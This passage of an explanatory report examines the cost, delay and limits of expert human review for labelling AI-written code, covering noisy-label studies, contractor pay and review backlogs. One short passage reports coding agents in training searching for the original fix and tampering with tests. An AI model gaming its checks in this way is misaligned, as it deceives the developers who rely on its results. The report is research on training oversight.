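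Gupta and Joshi attribute the conflict to the type of error. Plesner and colleagues reversed results at random, while Zhu and Kang's wrong answers came from the model they were training. The model already tended to give those answers, so it easily earned rewards for repeating them. Expert labels could have a similar problem if reviewers often miss the kinds of bugs the model tends to write.

The two papers' results are also closer than their titles suggest. Zhu and Kang found a loss of about 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong, which is within the uncertainty of Plesner and colleagues' results. The large losses occurred at much higher error rates.

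In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen models tolerated wrong labels in mathematics, which had featured heavily in their pre-training. A Llama model got worse at mathematics once half or more of the labels were wrong, and so did a Qwen model on less familiar problems about graphs. The Llama model's rewards during training were similar however many labels were wrong, apparently because it was memorising the labels, so a developer watching only the rewards would not have noticed the errors.

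Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which AI judges that were at most 81% accurate made the trained model worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In theory, a judge that is right 81% of the time should normally help if its errors are random, so those judges' errors were probably not random. These figures are not a general threshold, because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

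The experiment closest to expert labelling of code used mistakes that people had made. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries. One researcher proposed corrections and another checked them, and they corrected 372 examples (62%). They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on both the original and the corrected examples. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones. An adjustment to the training method meant to compensate for wrong labels did not consistently help.

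This is good evidence that correcting labels carefully by hand can improve a model, even with only 600 examples. But most of the original labels were wrong, so correcting them could help far more than it would in a dataset where one label in twenty is wrong.

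## What does expert labelling cost?

AI developers pay from about $50 to more than $400 for an hour of a professional programmer's judgement, and one usable label can take several hours. The best-documented recent project is near the top of that range. Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code*, published in June 2026, describes about 1,000 software engineers who judge code for Anthropic, which develops the coding tool Claude Code. They work through Snorkel AI, a data-labelling company that calls the project Marlin. Two of them said they received $280 per task and that each task took about an hour.

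### What the $280 pays for

A Marlin task has several steps:

1. The engineer picks a codebase from a list of thousands on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects.
2. They create a pull request, such as a new feature or a bug fix, and write a prompt explaining what the model should do.
3. Two models each write code for the prompt. The engineer does not know which versions they are.
4. The engineer compares the two results and chooses the better one.
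5. They write follow-up prompts to see how the models cope with a longer conversation.
6. Snorkel's reviewers approve the submission or send it back for more work.

One task was to write a security fix for MLflow, an open-source machine learning platform that downloads Python packages when it loads certain models. The fix had to stop attackers from inserting their own commands into the installation options, while still allowing every option on an approved list. To judge the two answers, the engineer had to think of possible attacks and legitimate uses that an overcautious fix would block. Another task required the models to reorganise how a program stores information about its own runs, without changing what the program does. For that task, the engineer mainly judged whether the new code was clearer.

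For its fee, Anthropic therefore gets a realistic task and a prompt as well as a preference. It could presumably reuse the task and prompt with later models.

Some coverage, including 虎嗅网's *Anthropic 被曝雇1000名人类工程师“培训”Claude Code，时薪280美元* (2026), presents the $280 per task as an hourly wage. The hourly rate was probably lower for many tasks, because some submissions went back and forth with Snorkel's reviewers. Competitors Scale AI and Mercor offer programmers up to $110 an hour, and a Marlin task that took two and a half hours with revisions would pay about the same rate. Snorkel says that its top experts earn over $3,000 a week, which is the pay for only about 11 Marlin tasks.

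### What programmers earn

Most programmers who do this kind of work earn far less than $280 an hour. On December 5, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* listed 350 open roles in coding and software evaluation. The median advertised rate was $60 an hour, and the typical range was $35 to $140. One advertisement seeking a part-time engineer to evaluate AI-written code offered $75 to $105.

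The site calculated these figures from 221 advertised rates on 16 platforms, so they cover much more of the market than two contractors' accounts do. But the site earns commission when people sign up through some of its links, and several of the advertisements were at least nine months old. Some rates were upper limits ("up to $100/hr"). The median is a reasonable guide to what companies offer, but it may be higher than what programmers take home.

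Some experts cost more than programmers. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney.

The hourly rate is also a poor guide to a contractor's income, because the work is irregular. Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors a combined total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 a day each across all professions, or a little over two hours' work at $60 an hour.

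Hourly pay for judging code may not have changed much since 2023, when Chen and colleagues paid contractors $23 to explain and repair faulty code, which took 27 minutes (about $51 an hour). But the tasks have become longer. Those contractors explained errors in short exercises, while a Marlin engineer has to understand part of a real codebase before writing the prompt.

### From an hour's pay to a usable label

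The AI developer pays more than the programmer receives, because a data company recruits the programmers, manages the work and takes a share. Neither Anthropic nor Snorkel has published the price of a Marlin task, but Mercor's finances give some idea of the difference. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of financial documents obtained by The Information, reports that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. At that rate, a developer would pay about $90 for an hour that earns the programmer $60. If Snorkel takes a similar share, Anthropic pays about $420 for a task that earns the programmer $280.

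Mercor expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. If contractors' pay were still the main direct cost by then, an hour for which the contractor is paid $60 would cost the developer about $136. Part of the increase in margin could instead come from products that need fewer contractors, such as simulated software environments for training models.

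Screening and training add to the cost before anyone produces a label. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) follows a writer, Katya, who joined a Mercor project after an AI interviewed her, she passed a background check and monitoring software was installed. She wrote prompts, ideal answers and lists of grading criteria. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. The project stopped two days after she started and never resumed, so Mercor got only two days of work from her after screening her. An AI interviewer makes screening cheaper, but somebody still has to check whether a programmer can spot bugs, as OpenAI did with its entrance test for SWE-bench Verified.

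If three reviewers each spend an hour on every comparison and are paid $60 an hour, 10,000 comparisons would cost $1.8 million in reviewer pay.

| Work | Hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Training 200 reviewers for five hours each | 1,000 | $60,000 |
| Three judgements on each of 10,000 pairs | 30,000 | $1,800,000 |
| Rechecking one judgement in ten | 3,000 | $180,000 |
| Total pay | 34,000 | $2,040,000 |
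| Price to the developer, if pay is two thirds of it | | $3,060,000 |

Suppose the developer then discards 15% of the pairs because the reviewers disagreed too much or neither program was any good. The remaining 8,500 pairs cost $360 each, six times the advertised hourly rate. Most of the increase comes from using three reviewers. The example also leaves out the time the developer's own staff spend writing guidelines and examining the results.

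Prices for recorded work in China are in the same range. Sellers there ask 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for some records of a user's steps through a task, according to 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). Workplace data that include the complete process can cost about 10,000 yuan, or nearly $1,500. These records show people working rather than judging a model's code, but developers buy them for the same stage of training.

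Chinese buyers have also started to calculate the return on such purchases by training models with and without a batch of data. They stop buying from suppliers whose data turn out to be poor. AI companies may therefore have unpublished evidence on whether labels are worth their price, evidence that published research on code lacks.

### The cost of a removed defect

At Marlin's rate, 10,000 comparisons cost $2.8 million in fees, or $8.4 million if three engineers judge each pair. Whether that is expensive depends on how the developer uses the labels.

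Expert labels are expensive if the developer uses them only to filter out bad code. As calculated earlier, a reviewer who misses half the defects needs about 10 reviews to remove one when 80% of the programs are sound, and about 40 when 95% are. At $280 per review, removing one defect costs $2,800 in the first case and $11,200 in the second.

| | Pay of $60 | Marlin fee of $280 | Price of $420, with a data company's share |
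|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 comparisons, one reviewer each | $0.6 million | $2.8 million | $4.2 million |
| 10,000 comparisons, three reviewers each | $1.8 million | $8.4 million | $12.6 million |
| One defect removed, 80% of programs sound | $600 | $2,800 | $4,200 |
| One defect removed, 95% of programs sound | $2,400 | $11,200 | $16,800 |

These figures are illustrative. A Marlin engineer invents a task and compares two answers, while the calculation assumes a reviewer who only accepts or rejects one program. That simpler review should cost less, though not necessarily much less, since OpenAI's contractors took about fifty minutes to review a few dozen lines. Removing a defect could also cost more than calculated. If reviewers caught only one in five of the defects in the better batch, removing one would take 100 reviews and $28,000 in fees.

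Few developers would pay thousands of dollars to keep one faulty program out of a training set when a model can write a replacement for almost nothing. The price makes more sense if the labels train a reward model. If that model scores ten million programs, $2.8 million in fees comes to 28 cents each. The value of those scores depends on how well the reward model judges code that no engineer has seen, and the coding labels that Wang and colleagues collected produced disappointing results on this point.

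AI reviewers are far cheaper than human experts. 虎嗅网 reports that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, ran 131,246 AI reviews of its own code in a month at an average cost of $1.19, or about $156,000 in total. The same number of human labels at $280 each would have cost nearly $37 million. Cloudflare uses its AI reviewer for a first pass and leaves architectural decisions to people, so the two services differ, but a human label that costs over 200 times as much still has to be much more useful to justify its price.

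### Does human data cost more than computing?

AI developers' largest expense is usually the computing power, or compute, they use to train and run models. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang, who also corrected the database queries described earlier, argue that human data may already cost more than training compute. They compared the estimated 2024 revenues of data-labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, with the compute costs of training leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1. The combined revenues were about 3.1 times the combined training costs.

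They also give two examples of individual models:

- SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, needed $360 of compute and 600 annotated examples. At $100 for each example, the data would cost $60,000, or 167 times as much as the compute.
- MiniMax-M1, a general reasoning model, needed about $500,000 of compute and 140,000 examples for reinforcement learning. At $100 each, the examples would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the compute.

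The $100 figure is an assumption, but Zhu and Kang point out that the data would still cost more than the compute at $10. If anything, $100 now looks low for expert work on code. At Marlin's $280, the data for SkyRL-SQL would cost $168,000.

The bigger weakness is that developers may not have paid these sums. Zhu and Kang say their MiniMax figure applies if a human labelled the data, "as opposed to being distilled from another model". Their calculation therefore gives the cost of having people make the data from scratch. A developer can also reuse an annotated example in its next model, but it has to pay for compute on every run.

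The comparison of industry totals has similar problems. The revenue of data-labelling companies comes from all their customers and includes work on products such as self-driving cars. The compute total covers only the final training runs of a short list of models. Zhu and Kang say in a footnote that they left out the costs of building data centres and of the research before a final run.

That research is expensive. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up only 9.6% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and training compute in 2024. The rest included spending on experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs took a larger share at two Chinese developers, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, over slightly later periods.

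If these shares were typical of the developers in Zhu and Kang's total, human data would have cost between 0.3 and 0.7 times as much as all research and training compute, not 3.1 times. This correction is rough because it relies on uncertain estimates for three companies. But figures for individual companies also suggest that human data cost less than compute. Scale AI's 2024 revenue, about $870 million, was less than a fifth of what OpenAI alone spent on research and training compute. MiniMax spent about $141 million on such compute in the year to September 2025, so even if it did spend $14 million on data, that would have been only a tenth as much.

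Zhu and Kang also report that data-labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024. The whole market can't have grown that much, because Scale AI alone earned $870 million in 2024 and the market would have had to be tiny a year earlier. They attribute the figure largely to Mercor, whose annualised revenue grew from $1 million to $100 million, so it looks like an average of companies' growth rates. They don't expect such growth to continue.

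Their narrower claim still holds up fairly well. Once a developer has a base model and a working training method, collecting expert data for a new skill can cost more than the extra training. That matters most to a small team like the one behind SkyRL-SQL, which can spend $360 much more easily than $60,000.

### Spending in 2026

Spending on human data has grown quickly since those estimates. Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents seen by The Information. About 91% of it came from developers of general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake, a competitor, has reached nearly $1 billion in annual revenue from AI training, up from $550 million.

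Compute spending is growing about as fast as Mercor's revenue, from a much higher base. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, and that its compute spending is growing about fourfold each year. Epoch AI reports elsewhere that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 3.4 times its average for a half-year in 2025, but some of that growth may be business taken from competitors.

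Figures for a single AI company's spending on human data are harder to find. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), an article on a recruitment company's blog, reports that *Time* magazine put it at roughly $1 billion a year for each leading company in 2025. That would be about 2% of OpenAI's 2026 compute commitment, but about a quarter of the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on research and training compute in 2025, so the comparison depends heavily on the company and the year.

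The *Time* figure may be too high for Anthropic. Epoch AI attributes all of the company's $9.7 billion of expenses in 2025 to compute and staff, so a billion dollars spent on human data would have to be counted under one of those categories.

These totals don't separate out what developers spend on judging code. Mercor's contractors, for example, include lawyers, doctors and writers. Code may account for a smaller share of the spending than its importance suggests, because a computer can check whether a program runs but can't test a financial analysis or an advertisement in the same way. According to 凤凰网, AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write grading standards for such work.

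### Would less spending slow progress much?

A high price doesn't show that the labels are important. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks they matter much less than the growth of the data companies suggests. In Greenblatt's estimate, AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each company's spending on experts who label or create individual pieces of data stayed at about $100 million a year. The argument has several parts:

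- Companies spend much less on this work than on researchers, and less still than on compute for experiments.
- Research into better ways of making or selecting data is a separate activity, and it would continue under the limit.
- AI is especially good at speeding up data production. Better models and better methods have done more than human labour to improve the environments used for reinforcement learning.
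- Most labelling requires decent judgement and not more expertise than the model has.
- Models improve in subjects for which they have had few expert labels. Anthropic doesn't seem to employ large numbers of mathematicians or security experts as labellers, yet its models keep getting better at mathematics and security.

The 25% is Greenblatt's personal estimate, not an experimental result. Greenblatt also thinks direct spending on data isn't growing very fast, which is hard to reconcile with Mercor's and Handshake's revenue in 2026. The first point is more plausible, since a billion dollars is a small part of a leading company's budget.

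The point about judgement fits OpenAI's experience with CriticGPT, where contractors helped mainly by deleting bad comments. It fits Marlin less well. If general good judgement were enough, Anthropic could hire cheaper people than software engineers, especially since its models are already strong at code.

A limit of $100 million a year would still pay for about 357,000 comparisons at $280 each, about 40 times the number of coding comparisons in NVIDIA's published dataset. A company that had been spending $1 billion would presumably keep the most useful tenth of its labelling, so it would lose much less than nine tenths of the benefit.

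Chinese developers offer a rough real-world comparison. The six largest together spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, an average of some $83 million each, according to a Forbes estimate in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. They have built capable models on budgets below Greenblatt's limit, although they also buy data in China. Some also learn from American models' output. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude. Expert labels that improved Claude could therefore have helped MiniMax without appearing in its budget.

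Will DePue, in *A Stargate for Data*, expects spending on data to rise instead, to more than $100 billion a year by 2030. DePue argues that developers are running out of free internet text and will have to pay for new data, so they should end up investing as much in data as in compute. The forecast includes licences for private archives and projects such as scanning books, so expert labels would be only part of the total. It would still require enormous growth, since Mercor and Handshake together earn around $3 billion a year.

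Anthropic could find Marlin worthwhile without agreeing with DePue, because even a small improvement in Claude Code could justify the project's cost. If each of the 1,000 engineers completed one task a week, their fees would be about $15 million a year. At ten tasks a week, the fees would be $146 million, which is more than Greenblatt's entire limit but less than 0.4% of what Anthropic now spends on compute in a year.

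## Can expert review keep pace with the code that models produce?

Experts can review only a small share of the code that a model writes during training, even if the developer can afford their fees. That is enough for some purposes, such as training a reward model, which needs only a few thousand labels. But the labels take weeks to arrive, and by then the code model may be making different mistakes. Each review also takes longer than it used to, because models now work on whole codebases, sometimes for hours.

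### Hours in a training run

Suppose a model makes ten passes through a set of 10,000 programming tasks and attempts each task 16 times per pass, producing 1.6 million programs. If each review takes an hour, roughly what OpenAI's contractors and Marlin's engineers needed, 1,000 experts working 40 hours a week would take 40 weeks to review them all.

Sixteen attempts per task is common, as in one experiment in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The total number of attempts in a run varies much more. The experiment in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) used 3,472 software tasks and collected 24,000 attempts. NVIDIA generated 1.2 million attempts to train its open model Nemotron 3 Super, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), although these included mathematics and dialogue as well as code.

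For its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) built 265,617 tasks from real software projects. In the usual set-up, the model attempts each task 16 times and continues to 128 attempts if between 5% and 80% of the first 16 succeed. One pass through all the tasks would therefore produce between 4.2 million and 34 million attempts.

| Training run | Attempts | Time for 1,000 reviewers, at an hour each |
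|---|---|---|
| *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* | 24,000 | 3 working days |
| Nemotron 3 Super, all subjects | 1.2 million | 30 weeks |
| Hypothetical run | 1.6 million | 40 weeks |
| MAI-Thinking-1 software tasks, one pass, 16 attempts each | 4.2 million | 2 years |
| MAI-Thinking-1 software tasks, one pass, 128 attempts each | 34 million | 16 years |

Even if all 30,000 of Mercor's contractors were programmers and did nothing else, they would need more than six months for the largest of these.

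Forty hours of careful reviewing a week is also a lot to ask. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company, in which the median respondent reviewed code for 6 to 10 hours a week. These developers had other work to do, so a person could review for longer, but 56% said reviewing drained them more than it had before AI tools. At ten hours a week, the hypothetical run would take 1,000 reviewers about three years.

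Developers avoid having experts review every attempt by using tests or a reward model to score most of them. NVIDIA's 8,857 coding comparisons, with up to five reviewers each, would have taken 1,000 people about a week at an hour per judgement. Experts have enough hours for that kind of labelling, so delay is a more serious constraint than reviewer time.

### Labels that arrive late

In Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model*, researcher Nathan Lambert describes buying human preference data for his team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The data arrived in weekly batches over six weeks. The team used the first weeks for calibration and hoped to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth, but it didn't, because the team was new to RLHF. Under the contract, people kept labelling anyway, and in the last weeks they compared outputs from models that the team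 had little confidence in.

Postponing the work isn't easy either, because data companies schedule their experts tightly. Lambert says buyers have to book people for coding or mathematics weeks ahead. In *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training with human feedback, Lambert says that much of the data from the first batches of a typical contract is thrown out.

Suppose reviewers in the first week reject many programs because they crash on an empty list. The developer trains on those labels, and the model learns to avoid the crash by catching every error and returning nothing. If the second batch of labels still covers programs from the old model, it contains more examples of the crash and none of the new fault. A reward model trained on both batches may give the silent failure a high score. The developer can collect new labels after each update, as Meta did in 14 stages for Llama 2, but each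 round takes more time.

Training methods differ in how much labelling delay they allow. Reinforcement learning allows very little if the labels serve directly as rewards, because the model is supposed to learn from its own recent attempts. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training steps that each use 4,096 attempts, produced by a version of the model at most one step out of date. With 1,000 reviewers taking an hour per attempt, training would pause for half a working day after every step. Microsoft AI allows more delay but discards any attempt from a version more than 40 steps old. One of its steps can use 12,000 attempts, so the same reviewers could need 12 weeks to label 40 steps' worth.

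Fine-tuning on examples is much less sensitive to the age of the data. When a run failed or a better base model became available, Microsoft AI restarted by fine-tuning a model on successful attempts saved from earlier training. Attempts from a range of strong versions of the model worked better than attempts from the final version alone, although those from very early versions did noticeable harm. Old labels on good solutions can therefore stay useful for some time.

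The same experiments give a reason to doubt how useful those labels are, because fine-tuning on a mix that included attempts with wrong final answers worked about as well as using only successful ones. But the models then went through further reinforcement learning, which could have corrected what they learned from the wrong examples, so such examples may do more harm when fine-tuning is the last step.

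Reward models tolerate some delay in human review because they can score outputs that no person has seen. NVIDIA trained the one for Nemotron 3 Super partly on comparisons that Wang and colleagues had published the year before, along with newer ones. Old comparisons keep some of their value because mistakes such as crashes still count as mistakes a year later. But the reward model may have to score new kinds of mistakes that don't appear in its training data. Partly for this reason, Microsoft AI supplements its reward model with AI judges, whose instructions it can change without waiting for people to label more data.

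NVIDIA's PivotRL method also reuses old work in reinforcement learning. It takes recorded sessions in which an expert system completed a task and finds the points where the model in training is uncertain about its next action. It then rewards the model for choosing an action similar to the recorded one. A developer could presumably do the same with recorded sessions from human programmers, which would let one expert's work serve many training steps.

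### From a few dozen lines to a whole codebase

The hour per review comes partly from OpenAI's study, where the programs were a few dozen lines long, but a coding agent may read many files, run commands, revise its approach and edit several parts of a project. NVIDIA allowed up to 196,608 tokens per software task in the training described in *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026). At about three quarters of a word per token, the log of the longest possible session would be about 147,000 words long and take about ten hours to read.

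A reviewer who looks only at the finished code will miss faults that are visible only in the log. Microsoft AI caught agents searching the internet or the project's saved history for the original fix, and tampering with the tests. Code copied from the original fix would look excellent to such a reviewer. The company had a language model read the sessions and asked people to check only those it flagged.

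The tasks are getting longer, too. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of 20 tasks such as reproducing a software library or cloning a product. The benchmark's estimates of how long an expert would need run up to 400 hours per task, while the agents get at most ten hours. If judging an attempt took a tenth as long as doing the work, a reviewer would need a week for one attempt at the longest task and nearly four months for 16.

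The reviewer also needs to know the surrounding code. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues described an AI-written change that fixed the reported problem but broke the way almost everyone views their email. The team noticed only after accepting the change. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research in which agents often missed chances to reuse a project's existing code. A reviewer has to know that the code exists to notice this.

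Paid labellers rarely get to build this knowledge. Microsoft AI's software tasks come from 94,044 projects, with fewer than three tasks per project. A reviewer could use what they learned about a project to judge dozens of attempts at its tasks, but would then have to start again with unfamiliar code.

Published measurements don't give a simple rule for how review time grows with the size of a change. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that earlier research found only a weak link between size and the time until a change is merged. The paper itself found a stronger link between size and the number of reviews and comments. The weak link with merge time makes sense, since a small change can wait for days before anyone opens it. Developers consider size a serious problem. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 47% said that the changes they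 reviewed were too large at least half the time. Asked how this had changed since AI-assisted coding arrived, 60% said it happened more often and 13% less often.

### A company that doubled its output

Software companies are already short of time to review the code for their own products. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study's records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

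He and colleagues estimated AI's effect on output by comparing the change in each developer's monthly pull requests after the developer started using AI tools with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. Average output per active developer roughly doubled, from 21 pull requests a month to 44, but they can't tell how much of the remaining increase was due to AI. Their figures for reviewing are simpler, company-wide comparisons over time.

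| | Before the push | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests per reviewer, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The number of detailed human reviews therefore grew mainly because more people were reviewing, and most of the additional pull requests were reviewed by AI or approved without comment.

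Detailed review never fully returned to its earlier speed. The slowest tenth of pull requests that received written comments used to take at least 63 hours from start to finish. This figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Overall waiting times fell again, but only because more changes bypassed detailed human review.

Even so, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues reasonably conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, because reverts should have jumped if the missing human reviews had been stopping many serious and obvious bugs.

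The result is much weaker evidence of how well people or AI reviewed the code. Developers revert a change only when they notice a problem and decide that undoing the change is the best remedy, so subtle bugs, security flaws and hard-to-maintain code can stay in place for years. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times, but pull requests rose faster. Bug fixes per developer rose about 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, and the researchers couldn't tell whether these repaired old faults or new ones. Better models or the AI reviewers may also have made up for the lost human attention.

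The silent approvals are the more worrying result for an AI developer. A labelling contractor with twice as much work could also keep approving code while reading it less closely. The dataset would grow on schedule but contain more false accepts, and no revert would correct them.

### Review queues elsewhere

The survey by Newman and colleagues suggests that this company is not unusual. Among respondents, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews than before AI-assisted coding, and 22% found it easier. Almost half said they now fell short of their own standard of thoroughness more often, and 19% said less often. Most felt that AI had made their own reviewing faster and better, yet those who used it for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. This suggests that AI review had not solved the problem, though it doesn't show that the tools made it worse, since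 people with the longest queues may have been the quickest to try them.

Figures that cover more than one company are rougher. Agents opened more than 17 million pull requests on GitHub in June 2026, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). If each took an hour to review, they would occupy more than 100,000 full-time reviewers. The same paper cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring developers' work. From each organisation's period of lowest AI use to its period of highest, the median time in review rose by 441.5% and the number of changes merged without review rose by 31.3%. Other things may also have changed between those periods.

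In open-source AI projects, the drop in human review seems to be concentrated among certain contributors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, the same as before AI agents were common. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. For "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%, though it was already only about half in early 2024, before they had agents.

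*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects often merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones, perhaps because the agents' changes were narrower. However, changes from four of the five agents drew more comments on average, so a faster merge doesn't necessarily mean less work for reviewers.

### Judging work that a reviewer could not produce

Hiring more people helps only if they can tell good code from bad. Lambert says data companies are short of supply and tend to favour well-known customers with large budgets. The shortage is likely to be worst for specialists. Many programmers can review a short Python function, but far fewer can judge a change to a database's storage system or a program for a graphics chip, and these specialists can usually earn good money writing such code.

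As models improve, reviewers will also have to judge code that they couldn't have written. They may still be able to, because judging is often easier than producing. Lambert argues that people can reliably choose the better of two answers long before they could write it. Someone who could never write a fast video player can still see which of two versions stutters.

Code is hard to review because the mistakes that matter may not show when the program runs normally. A reviewer can reject a program after finding one input on which it fails, but to accept it they need good reason to believe that no such input exists, which can require understanding the method almost as well as its author. This may be why OpenAI's contractors got worse at choosing between two solutions as the problems got harder, although they would probably have done better if they could have run the code.

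Reviewers may remain useful for finding particular faults after they can no longer certify that a program is sound. An AI developer could still trust a rejection that comes with a failing input, since anyone can check it by running the program. An approval is much harder to check, and its value depends on how well the reviewer understood the code.

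## What do experts catch that tests and AI graders miss, and the reverse?

Experts notice when code works but is wrong for the project, for instance because it will be hard to change later. Tests and other automatic checks are better at exposing faults that appear only when the code runs, and they usually give the same result every time, within minutes. AI reviewers can catch some problems of both kinds for a few cents, but in a November 2026 experiment, even the best accepted 45% of the faulty changes that had passed a benchmark's tests.

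### One function, five kinds of check

An expert who spots the bug in the shared-list function described earlier can reject the function and explain why.

A unit test catches the bug only if it changes one list and then checks the others, and somebody has to think of writing that test. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models trained to judge code, notes that code with accompanying tests is scarce and that writing tests by hand on a large scale is impractical. Automatically generated tests often cover too little of what the code does, and the right result for an open-ended task is hard to specify.

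Static analysis tools, such as Semgrep, inspect code without running it. Such a tool would flag this bug every time, but only if it had a rule against multiplying a list of lists. These tools also check style and formatting, but they can't check whether the code does what the user asked.

An AI grader is a model that reads the code, and sometimes runs it, before giving a verdict. It doesn't need a rule for each fault. It could explain the shared-list bug as well as an expert, or miss it and flag the function's name instead.

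User signals come from programmers at work. If a programmer keeps a function, the AI developer counts it as good. Many programmers would keep this one because it works until somebody changes a list.

| Source of label | What it measures | Cost | Delay | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Whether a professional would accept the code, and why | About $60 to $420 per judgement | Days to weeks | Missing subtle bugs; applying personal standards |
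| Unit tests | Whether the code gives the expected results on chosen inputs | Skilled work to write, very little to run | Seconds to minutes | Passing faults that no test covers; failing valid solutions |
| Static analysis | Whether the code matches known faulty patterns or breaks style rules | Almost nothing | Seconds | Missing faults without a rule; false alarms |
| AI grader | Whether a model finds a serious fault | Under 1 cent to about $1 | About a minute | Accepting plausible but wrong code; trivial or invented complaints |
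| User signals | Whether a programmer keeps the code | Almost nothing once the product has users | Hours | Rewarding code that looks right; missing bugs that appear later |

### Changes that pass the tests but not the maintainers

The most direct comparison of tests with expert judgement is METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on the machine learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly.

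The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. METR did not tell them who had written each change, and it mixed in 47 of the original human changes. They either accepted each change or asked for more work, and gave their main reason for any rejection.

The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, although their projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, to avoid holding AI models to a standard that human code doesn't meet. For example, a model with acceptable changes on 34% of the tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%.

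After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test-based scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that the maintainers would have merged their changes on about 23%, or about 33% after the adjustment.

METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing changes, even after the adjustment. On average, maintainers rejected about 60% of those changes before the adjustment and about 40% after it, which is slightly lower than METR's figure.

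The adjustment assumes that the maintainers were as likely to reject a good AI change as a good human one. It also depends on only 47 human changes, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and the gap anywhere from about 15 to 29 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. A single maintainer judged all the pytest changes and may have been stricter than the others.

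But strictness about final details doesn't explain the whole gap. METR also asked how close each change was to something the maintainers would merge. About 85% of the human changes were at least 80% of the way there. When METR applied this easier standard to the AI changes too, the results were very similar to those under the stricter standard.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes:

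- **Code quality.** The code was too wordy, for instance, or ignored the project's standards.
- **Damage elsewhere.** The change fixed the problem but broke other code.
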